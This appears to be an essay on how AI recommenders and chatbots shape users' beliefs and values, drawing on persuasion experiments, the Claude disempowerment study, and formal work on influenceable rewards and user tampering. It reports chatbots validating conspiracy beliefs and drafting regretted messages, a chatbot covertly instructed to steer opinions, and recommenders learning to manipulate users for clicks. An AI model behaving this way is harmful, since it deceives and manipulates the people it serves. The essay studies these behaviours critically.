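D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site to study how readers' reactions and the ranking of articles influence each other. In the extreme version of their model, a click gives an article one popularity point, while a click followed by a "highlight", the site's equivalent of a like, gives it 101. Left, centre and right readers each have a separate ranking, which only clicks from their own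 group can change. People with extreme views highlight more often than moderates, so the articles they prefer climb their group's ranking and moderates in that group click on them more.

In simulations and an experiment with human readers, this combination led people to more extreme and more divided reading than did a single shared ranking that gave highlights no extra weight. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people clicked on, so their results don't show whether anyone's opinions changed. But the loop lets a few enthusiastic users change what many others read, without anyone at the company intending it.

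### What happens in real conversations with a chatbot

People usually choose what to ask a chatbot, and those who ask for moral advice may differ from those who don't. The largest study of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, has no comparison group. The researchers, who found the verdicts on "toxic" partners, looked for the three forms of situational disempowerment: inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that are not one's own, and actions out of line with one's values.

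Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead him to believe the land is degraded scrub when it is a forest with endangered species. Or he might know the facts but give in when the chatbot presses him to put economic needs first, although the forest matters more to him. Or he might understand the facts and his own priorities but, short of time, ask the chatbot to draft a public comment and send one that doesn't express his position.

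The definition is about outcomes, so losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, doesn't count unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values. Deferring to someone doesn't count by itself either. Belief offloading is therefore disempowering only if it leads to one of the three outcomes. The definition also has a gap. The beliefs Joan formed because of the hidden posts were true, so they would not count as distorted, even though the way she formed them would be objectionable under most theories of autonomy.

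A user's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower the user. They compare this to a patient's dependence on a doctor, who controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. The potential for harm exists even if the doctor behaves perfectly. They counted harm as actual only when the conversation contained some sign of it, such as a user regretting a message they had sent or acting on a false belief.

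One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, and another graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. For value judgements, moderate meant that a user regularly asked the chatbot to decide right and wrong, and severe meant that the user systematically left moral judgement to it. The second model's grades fell within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time. That isn't a demanding standard with only four levels, because a "moderate" from the model counts as agreeing with a "mild" or a "severe" from the human.

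Anthropic published the severe rates in its own summary of the research. The rates of actual harm come from the full paper and include conversations with moderate potential, which is why the rate for actions can be slightly higher than the severe rate beside it:

| What the chatbot might distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
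| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Even at these low rates, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs. The averages also include programming, which accounted for about 40% of conversations and carried almost no risk. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. It was more common when users showed signs of vulnerability, emotional attachment to the chatbot or dependence on it. About one conversation in 300 contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

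In conversations that put users' beliefs at risk, the user usually brought a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user returned with a bigger one based on that confirmation. In the worst cases, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Some users then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. In conversations that put users' actions at risk, Claude typically wrote complete messages for them to send to partners or relatives. Some users who sent these messages regretted it immediately and told Claude "it wasn't me".

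Users' approval is a poor guide to these harms. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for them at an above-average rate. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values and regretted it, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Those users presumably didn't know the belief was false, so a company that relied on complaints would not hear from the people it had misled most thoroughly.

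Sharma and colleagues tested whether training with a preference model, which predicts human approval, encourages disempowerment. They assembled 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, such as requests to settle a moral question. Claude produced 32 answers to each, and another model marked the disempowering ones. The researchers then used a standard preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. If the preference model scored disempowering answers higher, their share of the selected answers would have risen steadily, but it hardly changed. Training on that model would therefore do little to increase or reduce disempowerment, although the marking was noisy and the prompts were not typical of real use.

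The study can't show how much Claude changed anyone. Joan might have concluded that her brother was toxic without asking Claude, or heard the same from a friend. The researchers saw one conversation at a time, so they couldn't follow users over time or learn what they did afterwards unless they mentioned it, and the counts of actual harm are probably too low as a result. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot had changed, its users had changed, or a different kind of user was leaving ratings.

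### Open and hidden persuasion

Experiments can supply the missing comparison, though the conversations are less natural. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Compared with chatting about a neutral topic, talking to the AI raised agreement by about 13 points. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, although they had picked the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000.

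The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether the partner had done so.

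This makes the argument that changed Joan's mind about the sports ground more worrying. It counted as rational persuasion because the chatbot's figures were accurate and she could look them up. But hardly anyone could look up 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and people in the experiment could not sense which ones were inaccurate. AI persuasion also affected how much money people gave away. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

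Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

In experiments like these, participants have a conversation on a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what would happen if a company secretly told a chatbot to push an opinion while people used it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for another eight weeks. One group used an ordinary chatbot. Another used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic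 income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and, at the end, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. Hidden persuasion shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

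One reason the effect was small is that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing mention in an answer about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a whole conversation about basic income.

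Users who were steered were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, so the steering wasn't entirely hidden. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that steered harder would risk making more users suspicious or unwilling to return. Still, the experiment doesn't establish that hidden steering is always weak. The instructions were restrained, the participants knew they were in a study, and a company could train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to. A real effect of even 1 point could decide a close election.

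X's feed ranking moved political attitudes more, by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks. The two figures come from different people and different questions, so the comparison is rough. One possible reason for the gap is that about half of the posts in an X feed were political, and the ranking could change the mix every time a user opened the app, whereas a chatbot mostly discusses a subject only after the user raises it.

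Another difference is that Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against people's views on a topic that few had asked about, whereas Claude mostly agreed with people about matters they cared deeply about. Agreement may have little effect on ordinary political opinions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested a chatbot that was told either to strengthen or to weaken participants' views on issues such as housing and immigration. The chatbot reduced their confidence in what they believed, but there was no sign that it could increase it. Agreement may have more effect on how Joan sees the quarrel with her brother, because she has no party or newspaper to tell her what to think about him, and perhaps nobody else to ask.

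### From opinions to lasting values

A change of opinion can be brief, but values, as Sharma and colleagues use the word, are deeper principles that guide a person across many situations. An experiment would have to follow people for some time to detect a change in values, and few have done so. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, and 2,782 gave new ratings. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The fundraising conversations no longer had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

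A single conversation therefore has a small effect. Repeated exposure might have a larger one, and the X experiment suggests how. Users who followed new accounts unintentionally caused themselves to keep seeing the same kind of message. No one has shown that a chatbot has a similar effect, although a user who returns every day for advice could be creating the repeated exposure herself.

Another obstacle is that few of the survey questions separate a value from an opinion about policy. One of the three questions on basic income was whether everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on. That is close to a statement of principle, but the main result averages it with two questions about a specific policy. In the X experiment, the priority people gave to crime or immigration did shift, and this priority reflects their values to some extent. Party identity, which probably reflects longer-held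 commitments, didn't shift in seven weeks. An average can also hide a large change in a few people, such as the Claude users who rearranged their lives around a conspiracy.

The most direct evidence about values is that Sharma and colleagues found no sign, among 1.5 million Claude conversations, that anyone had actually made a value judgement at odds with their own values, though they did find a few such signs in the separate sample of rated conversations. But their method could detect this kind of harm only if the user recognised it and told Claude so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had really changed would judge by the new values, and so would not see any harm to report.

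## Should an influence be judged by the values held before it or after it?

An influence that changes a person's values can also remove her objection to it. Suppose that over a year Joan's feed turns her from someone who follows council business into someone who finds it tedious. She would have objected to this change beforehand, but now she prefers her current feed and would complain if anyone changed it back. It isn't obvious whether the influence should be judged by her earlier values or her later ones.

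A person's approval of her own values can change along with them, so it doesn't settle whether to judge an influence by the values she held before it or after it. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks when people must endorse their values to count as autonomous. If it is enough to endorse the values while holding them, an addict may count as autonomous. If people must have endorsed them beforehand, many new parents don't count, because they didn't have a parent's priorities before the child arrived.

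### Sour grapes

In one of La Fontaine's fables, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes, so he declares them too green to eat. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to question utilitarians who measure welfare by how far people get what they want. By that measure, keeping the fox from the grapes doesn't reduce his welfare, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them. His preference is adaptive, like the one Bari may have formed for the life her family expected of her.

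Rubel and colleagues describe a workplace version. An employer relies so heavily on one skilled employee that he keeps promoting equally qualified coworkers instead of her. She comes to think that management wouldn't have suited her anyway, with its extra hours and unfamiliar people. If he asked whether she was content in her job, she could honestly say yes.

Adapting isn't always a loss. Stoics and Buddhists deliberately train themselves to want what the world can give them, and someone who does this arguably governs her life well. Elster objects to the fox's adaptation because it came from a process the fox was unaware of, not from deliberate training.

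A company may benefit when its users' wants change, if the new wants are easier to satisfy. This differs from the fable in which a fox stops wanting grapes it can't reach, because no one else benefits from the fox's change.

### Choosing for a changed self

Some experiences give people new desires instead of shrinking the old ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have known without going through it, and also changes her core preferences or goals. Paul's book on the subject opens with the chance to become a vampire, according to Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*. A human can't know what a vampire's life is like before becoming one, and would judge that life by different values afterward.

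In a more ordinary case from Pettigrew, a man without children loves his life, which he spends with close friends and at an evening club for disabled adults. He doesn't want to adopt a child, but he knows that if he adopted one, he would love the child and prefer being a parent. Suppose the government pushes him into adopting with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. Months later it reveals what it did, and he says he is glad, because the child has become the most important thing in his life.

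His approval would satisfy a well-known test for nudges. A nudge, such as putting the healthy dish at the top of a menu, changes how a choice is presented but leaves all the options open. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, hold that a nudge is acceptable if the people nudged would judge themselves better off as a result. This test may give no definite answer for life-changing choices. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) points out that people might be happy whichever way they chose.

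Even requiring a person's approval both before and after an influence can go wrong, as Pettigrew (2022) shows in *Nudging for changing selves*. Suppose someone values a life as a parent at 128 and a life without children at 120. After adopting, she would value the two lives at only 12 and 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards adoption passes the test. But the nudge takes her from a life she would have valued at 120 to one she values at 12.

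Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like citizens with different interests, and take a weighted average of their views. If the present self counts three times as much as the future one, adoption scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than 120, so the nudge is not legitimate. Pettigrew supposes that the man with the evening club values parenthood at 8 now and would value it at 128 after adopting, while a life without children would stay at 12. Adoption then scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, which is more than 12, and Pettigrew accepts that a government could legitimately nudge him towards it.

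That verdict depends on the figure of 128. A very enthusiastic future self can outweigh a reluctant present one, so a feed that produced fanatics would score well under this method. Pettigrew lets people give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, which would exclude some fanatics but not someone with a harmless obsession. The weights are also hard to set, because many people have never decided how much their future selves should count, and anyone planning to influence them would have to guess.

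### Software that can change the values it serves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state the puzzle mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action in some situation, a fixed reward function scores the result, and the situation changes. Training searches for the way of acting that earns the highest expected total reward.

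Carroll and colleagues add the person to this description. They write θ for everything in her mind that affects how she would evaluate the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each step then works as follows:

1. At time t the situation is s<sub>t</sub> and the person's state of mind is θ<sub>t</sub>.
2. The system takes an action a<sub>t</sub>.
3. The situation and the person may both change, to s<sub>t+1</sub> and θ<sub>t+1</sub>, with probabilities that depend on the action.
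4. Each state of mind θ has its own reward function R<sub>θ</sub>, so the same step can get a different score from each version of the person.

The model doesn't specify which version should do the scoring. Someone has to choose, and the choice can decide whether the system changes her.

Suppose Joan uses a news app for ten weeks, and each week is scored by how much she values what she reads. If the app keeps giving her careful local reporting, her values stay the same and she values her reading at 6 a week. If it instead mixes in furious posts about national politics, she values her reading at 4 a week for the first two weeks. By the third week she has acquired a taste for the posts, and she values her reading at 9 a week for the remaining eight weeks. Judged by her old values, those eight weeks would be worth only 2 each.

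| Whose values count | Keeping her values | Shifting her values |
|---|---|---|
| Joan's in each week | 10 × 6 = 60 | 2 × 4 + 8 × 9 = 80 |
| Joan's in the first week | 10 × 6 = 60 | 2 × 4 + 8 × 2 = 24 |
| Joan's in the last week | 10 × 6 = 60 | At least 8 × 9 = 72 |

Shifting wins under the first and third rules and loses badly under the second. Under Pettigrew's averaging, the answer would depend on the weights. If the new Joan valued all ten weeks of the shifted feed at 80 in total, shifting would win only if the old Joan's values had less than about 36% of the weight.

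The first row describes recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to favour the actions that score highest over time. Each click reflects the user's values at that moment, so the total counts her new values as soon as she has them. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases with two possible sets of values and a change that can't be undone, this objective favours changing the person if the average score after the change can exceed the best possible average without it, and if the system plans far enough ahead. The app meets the first condition, since 9 is more than 6. Shifting her values scores 26 over four weeks, against 24 for leaving them alone, but only 17 against 18 over three weeks, so the app meets the second condition if it plans for at least four weeks.

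Engineers could therefore make software plan less far ahead. But clickbait works immediately and loses users' trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead would account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer-term planning.

The third row is closer to how companies train chatbots on human ratings, because only the raters' view after reading an answer counts.

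Judging every influence by a person's original values can hold them to those values even when they would have changed their mind, although it looks safer. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie approves of while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging those patterns after he might have begun to question them. They call this lock-in. If Joan had already been hooked on furious politics when she started using the news app, this rule would have favored keeping that taste even if she came to doubt it.

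An assistant can also change someone by staying loyal to his original values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and to remain one even though he was miserable.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which either rewards questionable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective lets a system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would prefer the results to those of doing nothing, which may leave inaction as the only choice. Kanwal and Tran object in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that any system that shapes interaction influences what people want, so designers have to decide which influence is acceptable instead of trying to avoid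 influence.

No formula based on the scores alone can make that decision, as Carroll and colleagues show with two examples. In the first, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He objects beforehand, but afterwards he wants more conspiracies. In the second, an AI personal trainer can urge Diana to exercise when she is slumped on the couch with her phone. She objects while she is tired, but once she has energy she wants the trainer to urge her even when she is tired. Most people would stop the recommender, and many would allow the trainer. But the two cases have exactly the same scores, so a rule that treats them differently would need other facts, such as whether the conspiracies are true or whether Diana hired the trainer herself.

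### User tampering

Software can learn how to change people without being told that it is possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) demonstrated this with simulated users in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They call it user tampering when a recommender manipulates people's opinions to get more engagement later. The risk exists wherever a recommendation can change a user's opinions, those opinions affect her later clicks, and the clicks count towards the software's reward.

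In their simulation, a recommender offered each of five users with different leanings 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans also built in one way for the recommender to change users. Showing partisans articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

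The trained software showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist articles in the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. It switched to left-wing articles for the second half, when the users had become more partisan and clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It matched the tastes of the centrist user, whom it couldn't change.

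The software gained little from the manipulation. A crude recommender that chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. The software still arrived at the same plan each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

The simulation shows that software trained to maximise clicks can find and exploit users' susceptibility to polarisation, if they have it, without anyone intending it. It doesn't show that real feeds do this. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the polarising effect, based on studies of people who saw many opposing views on social media, and five simulated users are very different from a real platform.

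One proposed remedy is to reward the software for the clicks that a model of the user's earlier preferences predicts, so that changing her preferences earns no extra reward. This judges the influence by her original values, so it has the same drawback. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine a user who becomes interested in politics on her own. A system with an outdated model would keep politics out of her feed. To update the model fairly, engineers would need to know how her preferences would have changed without the software, and nobody has a good way to find that out.

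### What each rule would forbid

Education is a useful test for any rule about changing values, because it is meant to change them and most people want it to. Suppose Sam, aged eleven, thinks books are a waste of time. His teacher lends him novels, argues with him about them and makes him finish a few. At sixteen he loves reading.

Judging by the values held before an influence would count this as a loss, as it did with Joan's furious feed, because Sam at eleven wanted to be left alone. It would also rule out Diana's trainer and much of what schools do. The rule protects people from anyone who would change them for profit, but only by treating their current values as final.

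If we judge an influence by the values a person holds after it, Sam's teacher has done well, but so has a school that drills its pupils in obedience until they are grateful for it. The more successfully an influence changes someone's values, the better it looks by this standard, which makes the standard almost useless for supporting a complaint.

Requiring an influence to be acceptable under both the earlier and the later values would block the obedience school if its pupils objected at the start, and it would block Sam's teacher for the same reason. It would also permit some influences that leave people much worse off, as Pettigrew's example of the unhappy parent shows.

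The last candidate is the person's own view of how the change happened. Christman's test takes this approach, and depends on whether she would feel alienated from a value after reflecting on how she acquired it. Sam at sixteen could approve of a teacher who lent him books and argued with him, and reject one who had humiliated him in front of the class, even if both had left him loving novels. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that learn from people's moral judgements. A system ought to follow changes in those judgements that reflect a person working out what she really thinks, but it might ignore others, and telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change.

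The man who adopted a child is a difficult case for this rule because he approved even after learning about the blackmail. Pettigrew recommends asking people whether they are glad that someone nudged them, as well as whether they are glad of the choice, but a devoted parent may answer yes to both. A stricter test would set the outcome aside by asking him whether he would accept the same methods from someone pushing him towards a life he doesn't want. He would probably say no. An influence would pass this test only if it changed his view of emotional blackmail as well as his view of children. The test can still fail, because some influences do change both the outcome people want and the methods they accept, as in sects that teach their members to welcome pressure.

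Kanwal and Tran propose that a system may influence people's values if the changes stay coherent, rest on sound beliefs, avoid manipulation, leave people more capable, and win their endorsement on reflection. They judge endorsement by the values a person holds after the change, so by this limit alone, Joan's furious feed would be acceptable if she came to love it. The proposal must therefore rely mainly on the limit on manipulation to rule out such a feed, and applying that limit again requires knowing how the change came about.

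Of the four rules, only the one that judges an influence by the person's view of the process can distinguish Sam's teacher from the obedience school for the right reason. But users of a feed or chatbot seldom have the information this rule requires, and the influence may already have affected their judgement.

### Objecting before the change

Both problems are smaller if people can object before the influence begins. At that point Joan still has the values that the furious posts would replace. The news app could tell readers about plans to add such posts, give the reasons for expecting them to like the result, and let them respond before anything changes. If they can object only later, the change may be hard to undo, as the one-way effect in the experiment on X suggests.

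People can say in advance how they want to be influenced, even if they can't foresee the effect of each post. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18% of survey respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence users. Some worried about bias, while others wanted to make their own decisions. These preferences are about the method of influence, so people can hold them without predicting their future tastes.

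An early objection shouldn't automatically win, because that would bring back the rule of original values and its faults. Sam, for example, would veto his own education if he could. Paul's work suggests another reason for caution, since people can't fully judge an experience they have never had. A sensible arrangement would let an adult refuse an influence for herself and require the company to answer objections to its methods, without keeping everybody's feed unchanged. For someone who has used a feed for ten years, "before" is only relative, because the feed may already have helped shape the values behind her objection.

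A record of earlier views would help with changes too gradual for anyone to announce. Joan could write down once a year what she wants from the news and how she feels about the council, and read the old entries later. She might find that she has learned something, or she might be unable to say why she changed her mind. The record would let her notice a change she would otherwise have missed, though it wouldn't settle which view is better. It would also be imperfect, because the wording of a question affects the answer and, as Kanwal and Tran point out, asking people for their preferences partly creates them. She would have good reason to keep the record away from the company, which could use it to work out how to influence her.

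Recording a person's earlier view is different from enforcing it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Pettigrew discusses a milder device, an app that limits its owner to five minutes of social media. Both restrict a later self, and on many accounts of autonomy, removing options that self would have chosen reduces her autonomy. This seems justified when the later wish is a brief temptation, but not when the change of mind lasts for years. In that case, the assistant would respect Alice's earlier and later selves better by showing her the old request and letting her decide.

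Finally, people whom the influence hasn't changed can object on behalf of those it has. Joan's brother might notice that she talks only about national politics, and the town choir might notice that its audience has vanished. Researchers could compare people who had the new feed with people who didn't. With access to the software, they could also apply a test that follows from Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. They would train one version normally and another in a simulation where recommendations don't affect users' opinions. If the two then recommended different things, the first would be exploiting its power to change people.

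Outsiders have prejudices too. Bari's family would be quick to complain about a chatbot that told her about evening classes, perhaps only because they disliked what she had come to want. They should therefore have to show something wrong with how the chatbot influenced her, such as a lie or a hidden instruction, and Bari should have a chance to reply.

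## If an AI judged questions of value better than people do, why should people still deliberate?

Bari and her family need time to debate whether evening classes would be good for her, and they may still get it wrong. If a chatbot could judge this more reliably than any of them, it might seem better to ask the chatbot and do what it advises. Joan's council could likewise ask an AI system whether selling the sports ground would be right, all things considered, and follow the answer.

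The philosopher David Estlund examined a similar argument for epistocracy, or rule by the people who judge best. He thought the argument tempting but its conclusion illegitimate. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets it out premise by premise and asks what happens when software takes the place of the wise. Adapted to AI, it goes like this:

1. Some answers to public questions are better than others, whatever procedure people use to reach them.
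2. An AI finds the better answers more reliably than people do.
3. A decision is more likely to be legitimate if it comes from whoever finds the better answers most reliably.
4. So people should leave such decisions to the AI.

The question also arises in private decisions. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes the "track-record" argument that if a source is reliably right more often than you are, you should replace your own reasons with its verdicts, because mixing the two would make you less accurate. Suppose an AI gets 95 of every 100 yes-or-no questions right and Joan gets 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 32 questions, and Joan will be right on only three or four of those. If she overrules the AI every time they disagree, she will get 25 fewer questions right than if she always defers to it.

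It is doubtful that any AI judges questions of value better than people do, and hard to say how anyone would measure this. But an objection that relies on the mistakes of today's systems gets weaker as models improve. It is therefore worth assuming that an AI does judge better and seeing which objections remain.

### Objections that a better AI would weaken

Lange rejects the track-record argument and treats an AI's answer as one weighty reason among others. On this view, the user defers by default except in four situations: the question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable source disagrees, or the user knows something that the AI probably didn't consider. Joan might know, for instance, that the pavilion at the sports ground is the only place where the town's pensioners meet. These precautions are sensible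 with any real system, but none of the four situations would arise with an AI that had considered everything and was always right.

People who stop deliberating may also lose the ability to notice when the AI is wrong. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that relying on AI for moral decisions could cause people's moral faculties to atrophy. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) describes a wider loss, "capacity dissolution", in which people can no longer explain, challenge or refuse a result, even though the results may look better than ever. People can give up a routine calculation without losing anything important, but one of Yao's examples of capacity dissolution is a student who hands in a fluent essay and can't explain its main claim. Similarly, a council that had followed an AI's good advice for twenty years might have no members left who could tell if the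 advice became unsound.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that even if an AI made no mistakes for people to catch, people would need an independent check to know how reliable it was, and can provide one only if they still understand the subject. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this reason would carry less weight if someone had verified that the AI was reliable and shared human aims. Yao's argument helps less here because its "perfect AI" carries out tasks flawlessly but has no authority to choose the goals. That leaves open why an AI that would also choose goals better shouldn't have that authority.

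Mistakes about values are especially hard to spot because they can look like technical settings. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives the example of software that rates borrowers for a bank. The bank may care more about avoiding bad loans than about rating everyone accurately, and so accept that the software will reject some people who would have repaid. That is a choice about who should suffer from the software's errors, but a rejected borrower sees only a score. According to *Equity Bias* (2026), the British exam algorithm of 2020 systematically downgraded pupils from schools in poorer areas while its defenders called it fair and objective.

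In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) calls the danger "values laundering", meaning hiding a choice of values behind an appearance of neutrality. He divides the decisions of government agencies into three types. In the first, officials apply fixed criteria to large numbers of cases, such as benefit claims, and AI can help a great deal. In the second, they write technical rules, such as limits on air pollution, and AI can make the evidence easier for outsiders to check. In the third, they make trade-offs between values, such as how much economic disruption to accept in return for lower emissions. For these decisions, Caputo would use AI to set out the options and identify who would gain and lose from each, but he would leave the choice to democratic institutions.

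If an AI told Joan's council to sell without explaining why, nobody would see how it had weighed children's football against repairs to the school roof. Unless the residents examined the weighing themselves, they couldn't tell a perfect AI's answer from that of a system whose makers had built in their own preferences.

### Objections that would remain

The first premise is true only if the right answer exists before anyone discusses the question. That is plausible for some moral questions, since slavery was wrong long before most people agreed that it was. But what a town should care about most may depend partly on what its people decide to care about. Heidari and Mohseni draw on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who holds that deliberation among the people affected settles which scientific questions are significant. They compare this to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with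 certainty, its prediction could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

A town has reason to hold a discussion even if an AI can predict where it will end, because people also commit themselves to things while they argue. Residents who agree to pay a higher tax to keep the sports ground have made each other a kind of promise, which they would not have made by hearing a forecast that they would agree. Similarly, an AI could tell Joan that she ought to forgive her brother, but she would still have to forgive him herself.

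This objection applies only to some questions. Deliberation can settle which of several acceptable options a town will adopt. But if the residents deliberated and decided to ban one family's children from the sports ground, an AI that told them they were wrong would be right.

The third premise has a different weakness, because being right about a question doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide it for others. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) separates three questions about power: what it is used for, how people use it, and who has the right to use it. Better judgement helps answer only the first. Lazar counts the one-way ability to shape other people's beliefs and desires as a form of power, so the questions apply to a company whose chatbot advises a whole town, even though no one has to obey the chatbot.

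Danaher focuses on how decisions are made. He uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government organised around algorithms, which limit how people can take part in it. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He compares this to Amazon warehouses where software assigns goods to any shelf with room. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. Citizens who know only that a public system is meant to catch tax evaders are in much the same position. Danaher thinks they must be able to examine the factors the system uses, though not every detail of it.

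Lazar illustrates the same need with an imaginary town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, a stranger who says she is a constable orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The computer may have picked her, but you can't confirm it, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority over you. He therefore requires that any reasonably competent citizen be able to find out whether the people in power are using it legitimately. He thinks the powerful owe an explanation of how they use their power mainly to the political community, not only to the individuals they make decisions about.

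Perfect accuracy would not satisfy these requirements, but a town might satisfy them if its residents voted to let an AI decide only certain questions, demanded reasons they could follow, and kept the power to dismiss it. That would answer much of what Danaher and Lazar object to. The residents would still have to deliberate, at least enough to judge the AI's reasons and decide whether to keep it.

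Susienka's main objection concerns respect, and she argues that it holds even if human experts would agree with the AI's decision. Someone facing life in prison, or denied insurance coverage for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who understands what it means for a human life and takes responsibility for it. She has in mind serious decisions within relationships that carry a duty of care, such as doctor and patient or judge and defendant. Joan's brother could make a similar complaint. If she stopped seeing him because a chatbot advised it, he would have lost his sister to a decision she had not thought through, and learning that the advice was sound would hardly comfort him.

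How much this matters depends on what else is at stake. Most patients would rather have a correct diagnosis from a machine than a wrong one from a doctor who felt the weight of the decision. Susienka's objection better supports having a person take responsibility for the decision than ignoring what the AI found.

### Deliberation as people actually practise it

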